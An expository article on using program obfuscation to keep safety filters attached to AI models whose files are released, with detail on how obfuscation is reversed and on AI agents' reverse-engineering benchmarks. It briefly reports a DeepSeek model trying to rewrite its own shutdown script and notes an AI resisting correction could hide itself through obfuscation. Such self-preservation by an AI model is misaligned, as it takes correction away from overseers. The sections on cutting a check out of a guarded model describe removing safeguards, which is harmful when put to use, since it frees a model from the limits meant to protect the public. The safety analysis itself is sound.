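# Program obfuscation for protecting safety checks in released AI software

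## A safety check shipped together with the model it guards

Program obfuscation rewrites a computer program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. Software companies use it to guard trade secrets and copy protection, and malware authors use it to keep analysts from seeing what their code does. Cryptographers work on a stricter version that comes with a mathematical proof of security. More recently, some AI researchers have suggested using obfuscation to keep a safety check attached to an AI model after the developer has handed out copies.

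Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways in which AI could harm whole societies, work through a small example. A developer has a tool D that takes in an image and returns a paragraph describing what is going on in it. The developer wants to give D to the public but does not want people using it to target or study individuals. So the tool should refuse any scene with a person in it, and also any image that someone has altered digitally, say by adding a person or painting one out. Their solution is to train a second function A, simpler than D, which takes the same image and returns only true (acceptable) or false, and to wrap the two into one program, SD, short for "safe descriptor":

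```
function SD(scene):
    if A(scene) = true:
        return D(scene)
    else:
        return "unacceptable scene"
```

A guarded model is a program like this one, in which an input reaches the model D only if the check A accepts it. The definition isn't specific to pictures. For example, D could be a chatbot and A a filter on the questions people type into it.

Apple already sells devices with something close to SD. Its phones, tablets and computers include a language model of around 3 billion parameters that other companies' apps can call. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that guardrails Apple trained block harmful inputs. Unlike SD, they also block harmful outputs, in case someone has worded a prompt to get past the input check.

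Critch and Russell call it naive to do without A and instead train a new version of the model, D′, on data with no unacceptable scenes, hoping that D′ will be bad at describing people. Neural networks often cope with things that were missing from their training data. Developers normally want this, but here it means that a model that has learned to describe statues, shop mannequins and coats on hooks might also do passably well on people. Training can cost so much that a developer who discovers this problem can't easily try again. A is smaller. Critch and Russell don't make this point, but it follows from their design that the developer can also test A directly on the forbidden cases and replace it when the rules change, without changing D.

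The drawback of this design is that SD certainly contains the forbidden ability, which D′ might lack. SD includes the full D, still as good at describing people as before, behind a single yes-or-no test.

### A copy on the user's machine

While SD runs on the developer's server, that test is hard to get around. The user sends a picture and gets back a paragraph or a refusal. This is black-box access, which means the user can only submit inputs and see outputs. The developer can log requests, close the account of someone who keeps probing, and quickly install a better A. A user may still find an odd picture that fools A, but can reach D only through A.

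All of that is lost once the user has the file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, warns that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on examples they choose) until they stop refusing, and OpenAI could not add new protections or take the models back. It adds that businesses using the models might have to build their own versions of the safeguards that OpenAI's servers provide.

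Under a policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on December 3, 2026, a model cleared for its hosted service needs a second approval before the company releases the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) also reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI from about a week earlier. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The test measured the model's own conduct, not misuse by people, so it is only indirect evidence, but it gives some idea of how much of a hosted product's safety can lie outside the weights.

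The obvious response is to include the check in the download, as SD does. Whether this helps depends on what a user can do with the file. Programmers write source code, which is text with meaningful names and comments. A compiler translates it into machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and discards most of the names and comments. Companies often ship only the compiled version. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) counts this as a simple form of heuristic obfuscation, meaning obfuscation without a proof of security, and gives Microsoft Office as an example.

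Compiling a program does little to hide how it works. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its released code, or extracting parts of it, and the tools for it are good. A disassembler lists the machine instructions in readable form, and a decompiler reconstructs something resembling the source. Machine learning can now suggest replacements for the names lost in compilation that are good enough to help a human reader, as De Sutter (2025) points out in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*. An attacker can also study the program as it runs. *OML* (2024), a proposal for letting owners keep control of AI models that they distribute openly, describes attackers who save copies of a running program's memory or step through it one instruction at a time.

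SD is an especially easy target because its two large components, A and D, are connected only by one bit from A, true or false, and one branch that depends on it. D is complete in itself and works equally well when another program calls it. Critch and Russell therefore worry that a hacker could take a compiled SD apart and run D, the description part, alone. The hacker would not need to know how A judges a scene or how D describes one.

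Developers of commercial software have long faced this problem with licence checks, the few lines of code that stop a program from running after the customer's time is up. InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a developer, Doris, who sells a program to a customer, Axel. Axel can study the code, run it under observation, or alter it so that it skips the licence check. Ordinary encryption does not prevent this, because the program must be decrypted on Axel's machine at some point for Axel to run it.

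Some safety checks are released separately from the model they guard, so an attacker doesn't have to find where the two connect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes two OpenAI models that classify messages against a written policy. They are a separate download, under a licence that lets anyone modify them. A business that wants such a check has to add it to its own model, so anyone who doesn't want one can run the model without removing anything.

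### The proposal to obfuscate the whole program

Critch and Russell propose that the developer keep SD private and publish Ob(SD) instead. Ob is an obfuscator, a procedure that turns a program into another program with the same input-output behaviour. Users get the same descriptions and refusals as before, but the code is too scrambled for them to easily separate D from A.

Canetti's lecture slides, *Program Obfuscation*, illustrate mangling with two short programs that print the same prime numbers. In one, a function named "primes" runs two loops that a beginner could follow. In the other, the functions and variables have names made only of underscores, and a function that repeatedly calls itself replaces the loops. The second program is hard to read, but a patient person with a text editor could rename everything and understand much of it, so an Ob that has to hold a dangerous D in place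 needs to be much stronger.

Companies have used many ad hoc obfuscators to protect their intellectual property, but Critch and Russell dismiss these because somebody eventually breaks them. They cite an essay by the cryptographer Barak, *Can We Obfuscate Programs* (2002), which gives a reason to expect this to continue. Barak distinguishes "well-defined" security from "fuzzy" security. A digital signature scheme has well-defined security because cryptographers have stated exactly what a forger must be unable to do, so they can try to prove that forging is as hard as some known mathematical problem. With a fuzzy scheme, the inventor makes vague claims about security, an industry adopts the scheme, a hacker breaks it, and the inventor adjusts it and the cycle repeats. Testing does little to prevent this. Ordinary users who run a program for months will find most of its ordinary faults, but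 an attacker looks for the cases that the testers didn't think of. In 2002, Barak used obfuscators as his example of a tool that still had no good definition of security.

Critch and Russell want an obfuscator, Ob, with a proof of security, and they suggest indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient method can tell their iO-obfuscated versions apart. Critch and Russell call iO promising but, as of 2023, too inefficient to be practical. That has not changed much. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, puts the running time of schemes with cautious settings at "longer than the lifetime of the universe", according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*.

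Two research questions follow. The first is whether iO can be made faster for the programs that matter in AI, such as neural networks, even if it stays slow for programs in general. The second is whether iO can be built on safer hardness assumptions. A hardness assumption is the unproved belief that a particular mathematical problem has no efficient solution. Proofs of security for iO rest on such assumptions, and if the assumption behind a proof is wrong, the proof no longer guarantees security. Critch and Russell ask for constructions with safer assumptions because they want more confidence that future AI systems won't break the scheme.

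Critch and Russell cover all this in about a page. The definition of iO concerns telling two programs apart and does not mention cutting a piece out of one. They cite an article by cryptographers for the claim that iO can serve as Ob here, but give no argument of their own that it would keep D and A together.

The general idea was not new in 2023. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already recommended that if outsiders could modify or scale up an AI system into a threat to public safety, its code should be obfuscated before it was shared with the public, with more effort for greater dangers. It suggested similar measures inside companies, so that engineers could run experiments on a very powerful system without being able to read all of its source code. It also warned that a powerful AI system that resisted correction could use the same techniques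 to stop every human from repairing it, an objection the later paper leaves out. Even if a system doesn't resist correction, making it hard to tamper with also makes it hard to fix.

### Hiding the criteria, preventing removal, hiding the check

"Protecting the check" can mean several things, and a method that achieves one of them may do nothing for the others.

A developer may want to hide the *criteria*, so that nobody can learn by inspecting A which inputs it refuses and why. This matters when a filter loses its value once people know its rules, as a spam filter does, or when the rules themselves are dangerous to reveal, such as a detailed list of what a chemistry model must not discuss. Critch and Russell's developer doesn't need to hide the criteria, because the rules in the example (no people, no doctored images) could safely be made public.

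The developer wants to prevent *removal*, meaning that nobody should be able to turn SD into a program that answers the inputs A would refuse. A seller of software with a licence check has the same goal, since every customer already knows that the check looks at the date. Hiding the criteria does not prevent removal. If the developer obfuscated A perfectly but left the rest of SD alone, an attacker could delete A without understanding how it works.

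Hiding that a check *exists* is a separate goal. Malware writers have it, because a scanner that notices something odd is already close to detecting the malware. Research on software protection calls this property stealth, and De Sutter traces it to work from 1998 on how well obfuscated code blends in with the code around it. According to InformIT, software protection has most in common with steganography, which hides one message inside another. An AI developer might want stealth in order to mark or hamper suspicious users without warning them, and a dishonest developer might want it to hide a backdoor. SD as written has no stealth, since it outputs "unacceptable scene" every time it refuses. Apple is equally open. Its guardrails raise an error, and it advises app makers to tell the user that the app can't process the request.

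These distinctions affect how far the existing evidence applies. The largest review of the field, *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023), covers 571 papers, all about confidentiality, meaning keeping the contents of a program unread. It excludes work that deals only with integrity, meaning keeping a program unaltered. The two overlap, however, so the review is still relevant to removal. De Sutter lists four things that an attacker may be after: the location of some data, the location of some function, a working piece of the code, or an understanding of the program. Getting D out of SD takes the function's location and a working piece of the code. The attacker doesn't need to understand the program, which is the goal most people associate with reverse engineering. De Sutter also notes that attackers seldom restore protected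 code to a readable state, and often try to bypass the protection or work around it.

### The attacker

The literature on software protection calls Axel's position a "man-at-the-end" attack, because the adversary controls the endpoint where the software runs. The attacker has a full copy of the released guarded model, unlimited time, and nobody to count failed attempts or close the account. He can duplicate the file, run it on millions of inputs, pause it partway through a calculation, change one instruction and start again. He lacks the original SD, any secret random choices the developer made during obfuscation, and presumably the money or skill to train a D from scratch, since someone who had those would not need this one.

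"Unlimited time" here means that the attacker has no deadline, not that they have unlimited computing power. Like nearly all modern cryptography, provably secure obfuscation defends only against attackers limited to feasible computations, so someone who could run a computer for longer than the age of the universe would break the obfuscation.

An attacker needs nothing so exotic to defeat practical obfuscators. De Sutter and colleagues say that attackers with enough time and resources will always succeed, and that the defender's realistic aim is to make the attack cost more than it brings in. That can be a good aim for a business. The InformIT chapter mentions game developers who would be content with a few extra weeks without piracy, because most of a game's revenue arrives soon after release.

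That reasoning applies poorly to a safety check, because someone who wants D in order to hurt people may not be weighing costs against revenue, and D can do as much harm in its second year as in its first few weeks. Delay still helps, and *OML* argues that ordinary obfuscation deters the less dedicated attackers and slows the rest. Most people who would misuse a scene describer are probably not dedicated. But the protection lasts only until one skilled person completes the attack on Doris's program by analyzing it, tampering with it and distributing the altered copy, because those who download that copy need no skill.

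## How ordinary code obfuscation works and how it is undone

An ordinary obfuscator, much like a compiler, reads a program and applies a series of mechanical rewrites. Some obfuscators rewrite the source code, some the finished machine code, and some the intermediate form that a compiler uses in between. Developers usually stack several rewrites. None of these rewrites comes with a proof of security, so they are all heuristic obfuscation.

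Attackers have a fairly small set of methods for undoing obfuscation. They can run the program and record what it does, work through its calculations with unknowns in place of numbers, or search for shorter code that does the same job. The best method depends on how the code was obfuscated.

### Names and strings

Suppose SD contains a function called "person_in_scene" and the text "unacceptable scene". An obfuscator deletes the function's name or replaces it with a meaningless one. It also encrypts the text and adds a small routine that decrypts it just before the program prints it.

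Nobody can reverse the renaming with certainty, because the old names are no longer in the file, but neither the processor nor an attacker needs them. Encrypting the text is a bigger obstacle, since analysts often begin by searching a program for readable strings. In an unprotected SD, the refusal message would lead them almost directly to the branch that refuses. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake they made while building SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test for AI agents. An early version of one test program still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text. The agent was supposed to work out from the code what triggered this behaviour, but it found the trigger just by searching the strings.

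String encryption fails when the attacker runs the program. The program has to decrypt a message to print it, so the attacker can pause it then and copy the message from memory without knowing how the encryption works. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI Assisted Reverse Engineering or at Least Trying to* mentions a case in which a language model took apart an obfuscated library and recovered its hidden strings.

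Some protectors also encrypt the code. The program must then get the decryption key over a network or store it in the file, and white-box cryptography is an attempt to hide a stored key. The more elaborate protections that Spence and colleagues built decrypt each page of code (a block of a few kilobytes) only when execution reaches it, and encrypt it again once it has been idle for a while. A single copy of the memory therefore contains only a small part of the program in decrypted form, but an analyst who keeps copying the memory throughout a long run still gets nearly all of it. Spence and colleagues accept this as unavoidable on a machine that the analyst controls.

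### Branches with a fixed outcome

An *opaque predicate* is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but a reader has to work out. Take x(x + 1), where x is any whole number. One of two neighbouring numbers is always even, so the product is always even:

```
if x * (x + 1) is even:
    real code
else:
    junk code
```

The obfuscator has added a branch that seems to depend on x and a block of junk code that a reader has to analyze. It can add hundreds of these branches and blocks to a program.

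An attacker can run the program on many inputs and note which parts never execute. Those parts are likely to be junk, but the test doesn't prove it, because real code for a rare case may not execute either. In SD, the refusal code would look like junk to someone who had tried only acceptable scenes.

Symbolic execution can show that a branch never runs. The analyst's tool treats x as an unknown and follows the program, recording formulas instead of values. When it reaches the branch that runs only if x(x + 1) is odd, it passes that condition to a solver, a program that either finds a value of x that meets the condition or proves that none exists. No value meets this condition, so the analyst can delete the junk code in that branch.

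This takes a lot of computation in large programs. Each branch that really can go both ways doubles the number of paths to follow, so thirty in a row give more than a billion. A condition can also be too complicated for the solver to handle in a reasonable time.

### Flattened control flow

Control-flow flattening hides the order in which the parts of a program run. Applied to SD, it might produce this:

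```
state = 7
repeat:
    if state = 7:
        ok = A(scene)            (1 if acceptable, 0 if not)
        state = 2 + 9 * ok
    else if state = 11:
        return D(scene)
    else if state = 2:
        return "unacceptable scene"
```

The obfuscator has cut the program into blocks and put them all inside one loop, where the variable "state" determines which block runs next. With only three blocks, the code is still easy to follow, but a real function may have hundreds in shuffled order, with large arbitrary numbers for the states and much more arithmetic to compute each one. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) gives the example of a bubble sort, a beginner's sorting routine with one loop inside another, which flattening and two other rewrites turn into a long, tangled set of cases selected by numbers such as 1516223301.

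Recording the values of "state" restores the order. An accepted scene gives 7 and then 11, and a refused one gives 7 and then 2. For branches that no recorded run happened to take, symbolic execution of a single block gives every value that "state" can have when the block ends. D810, a free tool, combines simulated execution with backward tracing of variables and a library of known patterns. Most such tools depend on handwritten rules and cope badly with obfuscators that their makers didn't have in mind, according to *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*

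### A private machine

In obfuscation, virtualization means translating part of a program from ordinary machine code into a made-up instruction set. The output is a list of numbers that encode the new instructions, together with an interpreter, a loop that reads one number at a time and jumps to the small routine (the *handler*) that carries out that instruction. A disassembler can list the interpreter's code, but that code looks much the same whether the numbers encode a tax calculation or a check on photographs. The obfuscator can also change the instruction set for every release, so a tool written for one release may not work on the next.

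To undo this, an analyst works out what each handler does, writes a disassembler for the private language, and then reads the program. Working out the handlers takes most of the effort, but the analyst needs to study each one only once.

*Program synthesis* speeds this up. A synthesis tool feeds a handler some inputs, records the outputs, and searches for the shortest formula that gives the same results. If a handler turns 5 and 3 into 8, and 10 and 1 into 11, it probably adds. An analyst can also record a run and keep only the calculations that affected the output. This removes the interpreter's bookkeeping but recovers only the paths the run took. Developers can respond by putting one private machine inside another.

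### Mixed Boolean-arithmetic

Processors have two families of operations on whole numbers. Arithmetic operations such as addition treat a number as a quantity, and Boolean ones such as AND and XOR treat it as a row of separate bits. AND gives 1 in each position where both numbers have a 1. XOR gives 1 where exactly one of them does. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic replaces a simple calculation with an equivalent one that uses both families, for example:

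x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

With x = 5 and y = 3, it works out like this:

```
x          =  101  =  5
y          =  011  =  3
x XOR y    =  110  =  6
x AND y    =  001  =  1
6 + 2 * 1  =  8
```

The identity is ordinary column addition split into two steps. XOR adds each column without carrying. AND marks the columns that produce a carry, where both numbers have a 1, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left.

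The right-hand side still contains a plus sign, so the obfuscator can apply the identity again. The sum 6 + 2 becomes (6 XOR 2) + 2(6 AND 2), which is 4 + 2 × 2, again 8. After several rounds with different identities, one addition can fill a page. The same trick can disguise the condition in an opaque predicate, making it harder for the solver to handle.

A tool with a rule for the identity can find the pattern on the right and replace it with x + y. This is simplification by rewriting, and it works as long as the obfuscator used identities that the tool has rules for. Program synthesis doesn't require such rules because it works from samples of the code's inputs and outputs. A sample in which 5 and 3 give 8 rules out x − y, which gives 2, x OR y, which gives 7, and x times y, which gives 15. Further samples rule out other candidates until x + y is the shortest one left.

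Agreement on a few samples isn't proof, so a tool should then use a solver to check whether the two expressions can ever differ. GooMBA, another free tool, does this after simplifying the expression. Synthesis finds only short formulas, so it fails when the original calculation was long and irregular and has no short equivalent.

### Cutting out a check without understanding it

All of these methods are meant to produce readable code, but someone who only wants to extract D from SD doesn't need it. They need to know where D starts, what form its input takes, and where its output appears.

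Recording is well suited to finding that boundary. If the attacker submits one acceptable scene and one unacceptable scene, D runs only for the acceptable one. D would also be easy to notice because A is simpler, so D does most of the computing.

Spence and colleagues say that a conventional check is "one instruction away from being removed". Their protections follow a rule they call "fold, don't branch". A conventional program checks whether a debugger (a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program) is attached, and quits if one is. Their version uses the measurement that detects a debugger to calculate a decryption key. If a debugger is attached, the key comes out wrong and the next piece of code decrypts to garbage. The attacker has no yes-or-no decision to change, and the crash doesn't reveal which defence caused it.

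Tying D to A in this way would probably not protect D for long. Folding works for measurements that come out the same on every honest run, such as whether somebody has altered the code. A's verdict depends on the photograph, and an attacker can honestly submit one of an empty street. A accepts it, the program computes the right key, and D is decrypted in the memory of the attacker's computer, where it can describe people just as well as streets. Spence and colleagues also saw attackers move the decryption routines into their own program and call them from there, without altering the defences. They added further layers to prevent this, but concede that in the versions without a licence server an attacker could in principle still recompute the keys from the file.

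Limited evidence suggests that removing a check is easier than understanding the program that contains it. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, gave AI agents a contest program that shut down whenever it detected a debugger. Agents patched out that check and continued debugging, but only one of the five set-ups recovered the secret password, which required understanding the program. Nearly all tests of AI agents require this kind of understanding, so an agent that fails one might still be able to remove a check.

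### What obfuscation costs an attacker

In April 2026, researchers at Elastic Security Labs, part of the software company Elastic, ran a controlled comparison for *The Cost of Understanding*. They compiled 22 versions of a small program that accepts a single eight-character password. One version had no obfuscation, and the other 21 used different combinations of rewrites from Tigress, an academic obfuscator. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to recover the password from each version by reading the code, without running it.

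Two runs hung for technical reasons. The agent solved 8 of the other 20, including the version without obfuscation. It failed on all seven of the heaviest combinations, although it made partial progress on one. Elastic then repeated six of the obfuscated versions it had solved, with Tigress set to its most aggressive options, and the agent solved all six again.

| Protection | Default options | Most aggressive options |
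|---|---|---|
| None | 1 min 55 s, $0.43 | 1 min 32 s, $0.36 |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 2 min 20 s, $0.47 | 4 min 8 s, $0.71 |
| Encoded constants + mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 6 min 13 s, $1.08 | 6 min 46 s, $1.21 |
| Flattening | 6 min 56 s, $1.27 | 9 min 32 s, $1.69 |
| Flattening + mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 8 min 3 s, $1.47 | 34 min 53 s, $6.60 |
| Virtualization + mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 19 min 5 s, $3.85 | 28 min 3 s, $5.96 |
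| Virtualization | 25 min 28 s, $6.00 | 25 min 31 s, $5.07 |

At default options, mixed Boolean-arithmetic alone added 25 seconds, while virtualization multiplied the time by 13 and the cost by 14. The individual numbers are noisy. Virtualization took longer on its own than with a second layer added, and it cost less when Elastic made it stronger. Both results make sense only as variation between runs.

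The agent's failures are also weaker evidence that obfuscation works than they seem. A supervising copy of Claude stopped any run that seemed stuck, usually after $2 to $6. The ban on running the program also mattered, because all four versions that create their machine code only while running defeated the agent, and a recording would have helped most with these. Elastic concludes that obfuscation still works against a company that wants to process thousands of samples automatically and cheaply, but thinks the agent could have finished the hard cases with more time, money and a little guidance. Someone who wants D has only one program to break and may be willing to spend far more than $6.

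### AI agents on programs that are only compiled

Compiled programs without deliberate obfuscation are a useful baseline, and the best models of 2026 understand small ones about as well as skilled people do. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two programs that 48 human analysts had already studied for *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026). One program used a custom network protocol and the other was an encrypted file manager, and Doria and colleagues report no deliberate obfuscation in either. Humans and models both worked from the code without running it and were scored on a seven-point scale for how much they understood.

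The ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program averaged 6.7 points on the first and 5.5 on the second. GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8 and 6.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.6 and 6.0, and Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 and 6.2. These three models took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for the people. The other six models did much worse, and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on the first program. Kimi K3 matters most here because anyone can download it, and an attacker can run it on their own hardware, where no provider could refuse the job or notice it.

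Results from two small programs are weak evidence about large ones. The strong agents collected code from throughout the program and rarely went back to it, an approach that requires holding a lot of text at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that 2% to 39%, depending on the group, were too long for a model that can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

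*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) used even smaller programs. A crackme is a practice program that accepts only the right password, serial number or file. The benchmark has twelve newly generated crackmes, with 17 to 54 lines of source code each, and eight public ones. Most of the twelve were only compiled, with the function names removed, but a few had opaque predicates, decryption at run time or a tiny private machine. Each model had five minutes and three guesses per program, and could run the program. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of the 12 new programs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 and Kimi K2 solved 5. On the 8 public programs, they solved 3, 2 and 1. The failures are weak evidence that a program is well protected, because a real attacker could spend much longer than five minutes on it.

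The successes don't show much either, because the effort required depends so heavily on a program's size. Spence and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol reverse engineer two unobfuscated file compressors they had written from scratch. The small one, with about 1,100 lines, took under five minutes and cost $0.90 on average. The full-sized one took 95 minutes and cost $31. They also measured the effect of deleting names from otherwise unprotected programs. Of the eight models they tested, the four weakest lost between 50% and 71% of their score, three stronger ones lost 10% to 15%, and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, lost nothing.

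### AI agents on obfuscated programs

*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* is the largest of these studies by number of programs, and it used deliberate obfuscation throughout. It applied six rewrites, in all 63 possible combinations, to 2,092 short C and C++ programs. Compiling the results for four types of processor at four optimization settings gave more than two million versions. The study then gave models individual functions in the C-like form that a decompiler produces, and asked for a clean version.

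The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. With all six rewrites applied at once, DeepSeek-R1 scored 63% for preserving the function's meaning, and a model trained specially for deobfuscation scored 58%.

These percentages measure how similar a cleaned-up function is to the original, because decompiled code usually can't run and the researchers could not test whether it gave the right outputs. On functions with only bogus branches added, the obfuscated code scored 71% before any model processed it. The best model raised this to 73%. DeepSeek-R1 lowered it to 69%, though it cut a standard measure of reading effort by almost two thirds. So these models were good at shortening obfuscated code but much worse at preserving its meaning.

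Nishizaka and colleagues tested whole agents, equipped with debuggers and other tools, in the versions available in December 2025. They used 24 programs from that year's hacking contests, most with deliberate protections, and allowed up to three attempts at each. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19. Claude Code solved 15 with a decompiler and 17 without one, and Codex CLI solved 14 either way. Since neither Claude Code nor Codex CLI did worse without a decompiler, protections that work by confusing decompilers may do little to stop such agents.

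They also read the logs of failed runs and found four recurring weaknesses. Agents assumed that unfamiliar code followed patterns common in their training data, trusted misleading evidence, lost track of earlier findings in long runs, and stuck with plans that weren't working. In one program, the password routine had the structure of a cipher called XTEA but contained constants that resembled those of other ciphers. In several runs, agents settled on the wrong cipher and never corrected the mistake. On another program, agents resorted to symbolic execution and ran into the explosion of paths, but in some runs they continued anyway. No agent solved one program that was very hard to debug, but no human team had solved it during the contest either.

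As late as April 2026, *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* argued that agents rely on patterns from their training, so unfamiliar obfuscation disrupts them and they are likely to fail on obfuscated commercial software.

SRE-Bench tested that expectation a few months later. Spence and colleagues spent over 5,000 expert hours writing 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs include games, file compressors, harmless imitation malware, network software and the built-in software of a fictional chip. The team compiled the programs into 262 versions. Of these, 128 are only compiled, and another 128 have added protection that draws on 44 techniques, more than half of which have no public implementation. The other six are versions of the chip software, which has its own protection. Each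 version comes with six automatically graded tasks.

The first test covered eight models as ordinary customers get them, with the providers' safeguards on, and compared protected and unprotected versions compiled in the same way. Protection reduced the number of tasks Claude Fable 5.1 completed from 5.33 out of six to 0.32, and the number GPT-5.6 Sol completed from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra completed 0.10 fewer. The cost per completed task rose by a factor of 1.5 for Astra, from $2.15 to $3.18, by 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by between 9 and 35 for most of the weaker models.

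Astra's public score, though, covers only the 181 of 262 versions that produced a gradable result. The model fully solved 149 of those, or 82%. It often refused the other 81 as a possible security risk, and refusals stopped it more often than difficult programs did. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for the same 262 versions and scores an unfinished one as zero, which would make Astra's figure 57%.

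Spence and colleagues also tested five models without safeguards or spending limits, in set-ups unavailable to customers. Astra fully solved 88.0% of all 262 versions on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same figures, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures combine compiled-only and obfuscated versions, but Astra did about as well on both. On a single attempt, it solved 88.7% of the compiled-only versions and between 82.8% and 90.6% of the obfuscated ones, depending on the type of protection. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85.2% of the compiled-only versions and between 70.3% and 87.5% of the obfuscated ones.

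Spence and colleagues caution that the four-attempt figure depends on a private grader to identify the correct answer, which someone facing an unknown program wouldn't have. Lacking a grader is a serious problem for a malware analyst, but not for someone attacking SD, who can submit a photograph of a person and see whether a description comes back.

SRE-Bench is a limited guide to commercial software, which can run to millions of lines. Its protections are also an early in-house design, which Spence and colleagues built to make analysis harder and don't present as unbreakable. Size probably wouldn't help SD much, because the code that connects A to D is short and most of a model like D consists of learned numbers. Obfuscating those numbers is a different problem from obfuscating code.

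### Protection aimed at AI agents

Some defenders have started to design for agents instead of people. Spence and colleagues added notices to their programs that politely asked an AI not to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 recognized the notices as irrelevant in a single step, and in one case a notice helped an agent find the protected code. Elastic's hidden instructions also failed against Claude Opus 4.6. Planted text can work on less careful systems. In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) got two models to propose an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, compared with none of 40 with clean programs. However, simple controls outside the model could block the action.

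Elastic's researchers had more success when they had Claude write a protector that wraps a program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each containing part of the key to the next. A computer decrypts the layers quickly when it runs the program. An agent that was only allowed to read the code had to rebuild the decryption in its own slower scripts, and it ran out of budget before reaching the program inside. But the program is decrypted in memory every time it starts, so an attacker who can run it can let the protector remove all the layers and then copy the decrypted program.

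## How long heuristic protection has lasted in contests and in commerce

In white-box cryptography, a designer hides a secret key in a program that encrypts or signs data, then publishes the program. This is a clearer test of obfuscation than most, because an attack succeeds if it recovers the key, and nobody has to judge how well the attacker understood the program. Cryptographers have built and broken such programs in public since 2002, and the record is better documented than for any other kind of heuristic obfuscation.

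Companies want heuristic protection to work because phones often have no secure place to store a key. On those phones, an app for contactless payments or streamed films has to carry its key in its own code, on a device that the user controls.

### Hiding a key in lookup tables

Stanley Chow and three colleagues published the first designs in 2002, including one for AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. AES works on 16 bytes at a time and repeats the same few steps in rounds. In each round it XORs every byte x with a secret key byte k, then replaces the result using a public substitution table S, which gives S(x XOR k).

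A designer can compute this value in advance for all 256 possible bytes and ship only the table, so that k appears nowhere in the program. An attacker can still recover k by looking up the entry for x = 0, which is S(k), and using the public table S in reverse.

Chow and colleagues therefore scrambled the tables with random encodings. If an encoding turns 5 into 9, the designer stores 9 where the table should hold 5, and builds the next table so that position 9 holds what position 5 would have held. Each table cancels the scrambling of the one before it, so the program still encrypts correctly, but no single table contains any information about the key.

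Several tables together do contain such information, and in 2004 Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi recovered the key by analyzing connected tables as a group. The encodings inside the group cancel, leaving a piece of ordinary AES, whose structure is public, with scrambling only at its two ends. Other designers then proposed improved versions, but by 2020 attackers had broken every public design. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) describes how attackers broke the new designs shortly after they appeared or, in some cases, years later.

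### Finding the key with statistics

Each of those attacks required an expert to study a particular design. In 2016, Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen introduced differential computation analysis (DCA), which requires almost no knowledge of the design. They adapted it from an attack on smart cards that measures a card's power consumption while it encrypts. Someone attacking software can get more precise data by recording the exact values that the program computes.

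The attacker runs the program on many known inputs and records these values. They then guess one key byte, say 17. If the guess is right, they can calculate a bit that AES must produce internally in each run, such as the first bit of S(x XOR 17). A computer searches the recordings for a position where the recorded bit tends to match the calculated one. Here is an invented example for one position:

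```
run                          1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
recorded bit                 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1
calculated, if key byte 17   0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1    7 of 8 match
calculated, if key byte 18   1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0    4 of 8 match
```

A wrong guess matches about half the time. The right guess matches noticeably more or less often if the scrambled bit is at least moderately correlated with the real one, and the encodings in Chow's design often leave such a correlation. A real attack needs more than eight runs, because with so few, some wrong guesses will match well by chance. The attacker can test each key byte separately, so a 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128.

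The usual defence is masking, which replaces a sensitive bit x with several random-looking bits, called shares, whose XOR is x. With three shares, x = x1 XOR x2 XOR x3, and any two shares together reveal nothing about x. An attacker who knew which three to combine could still recover x.

### The WhibOx contests

Since 2017, organizers have held four public contests called WhibOx alongside CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. Designers post the source code of a program with a hidden key, anonymously if they like, and anyone can download it immediately and try to extract the key. Attackers eventually broke every entry.

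| Year | Hidden key for | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | almost 5 days |

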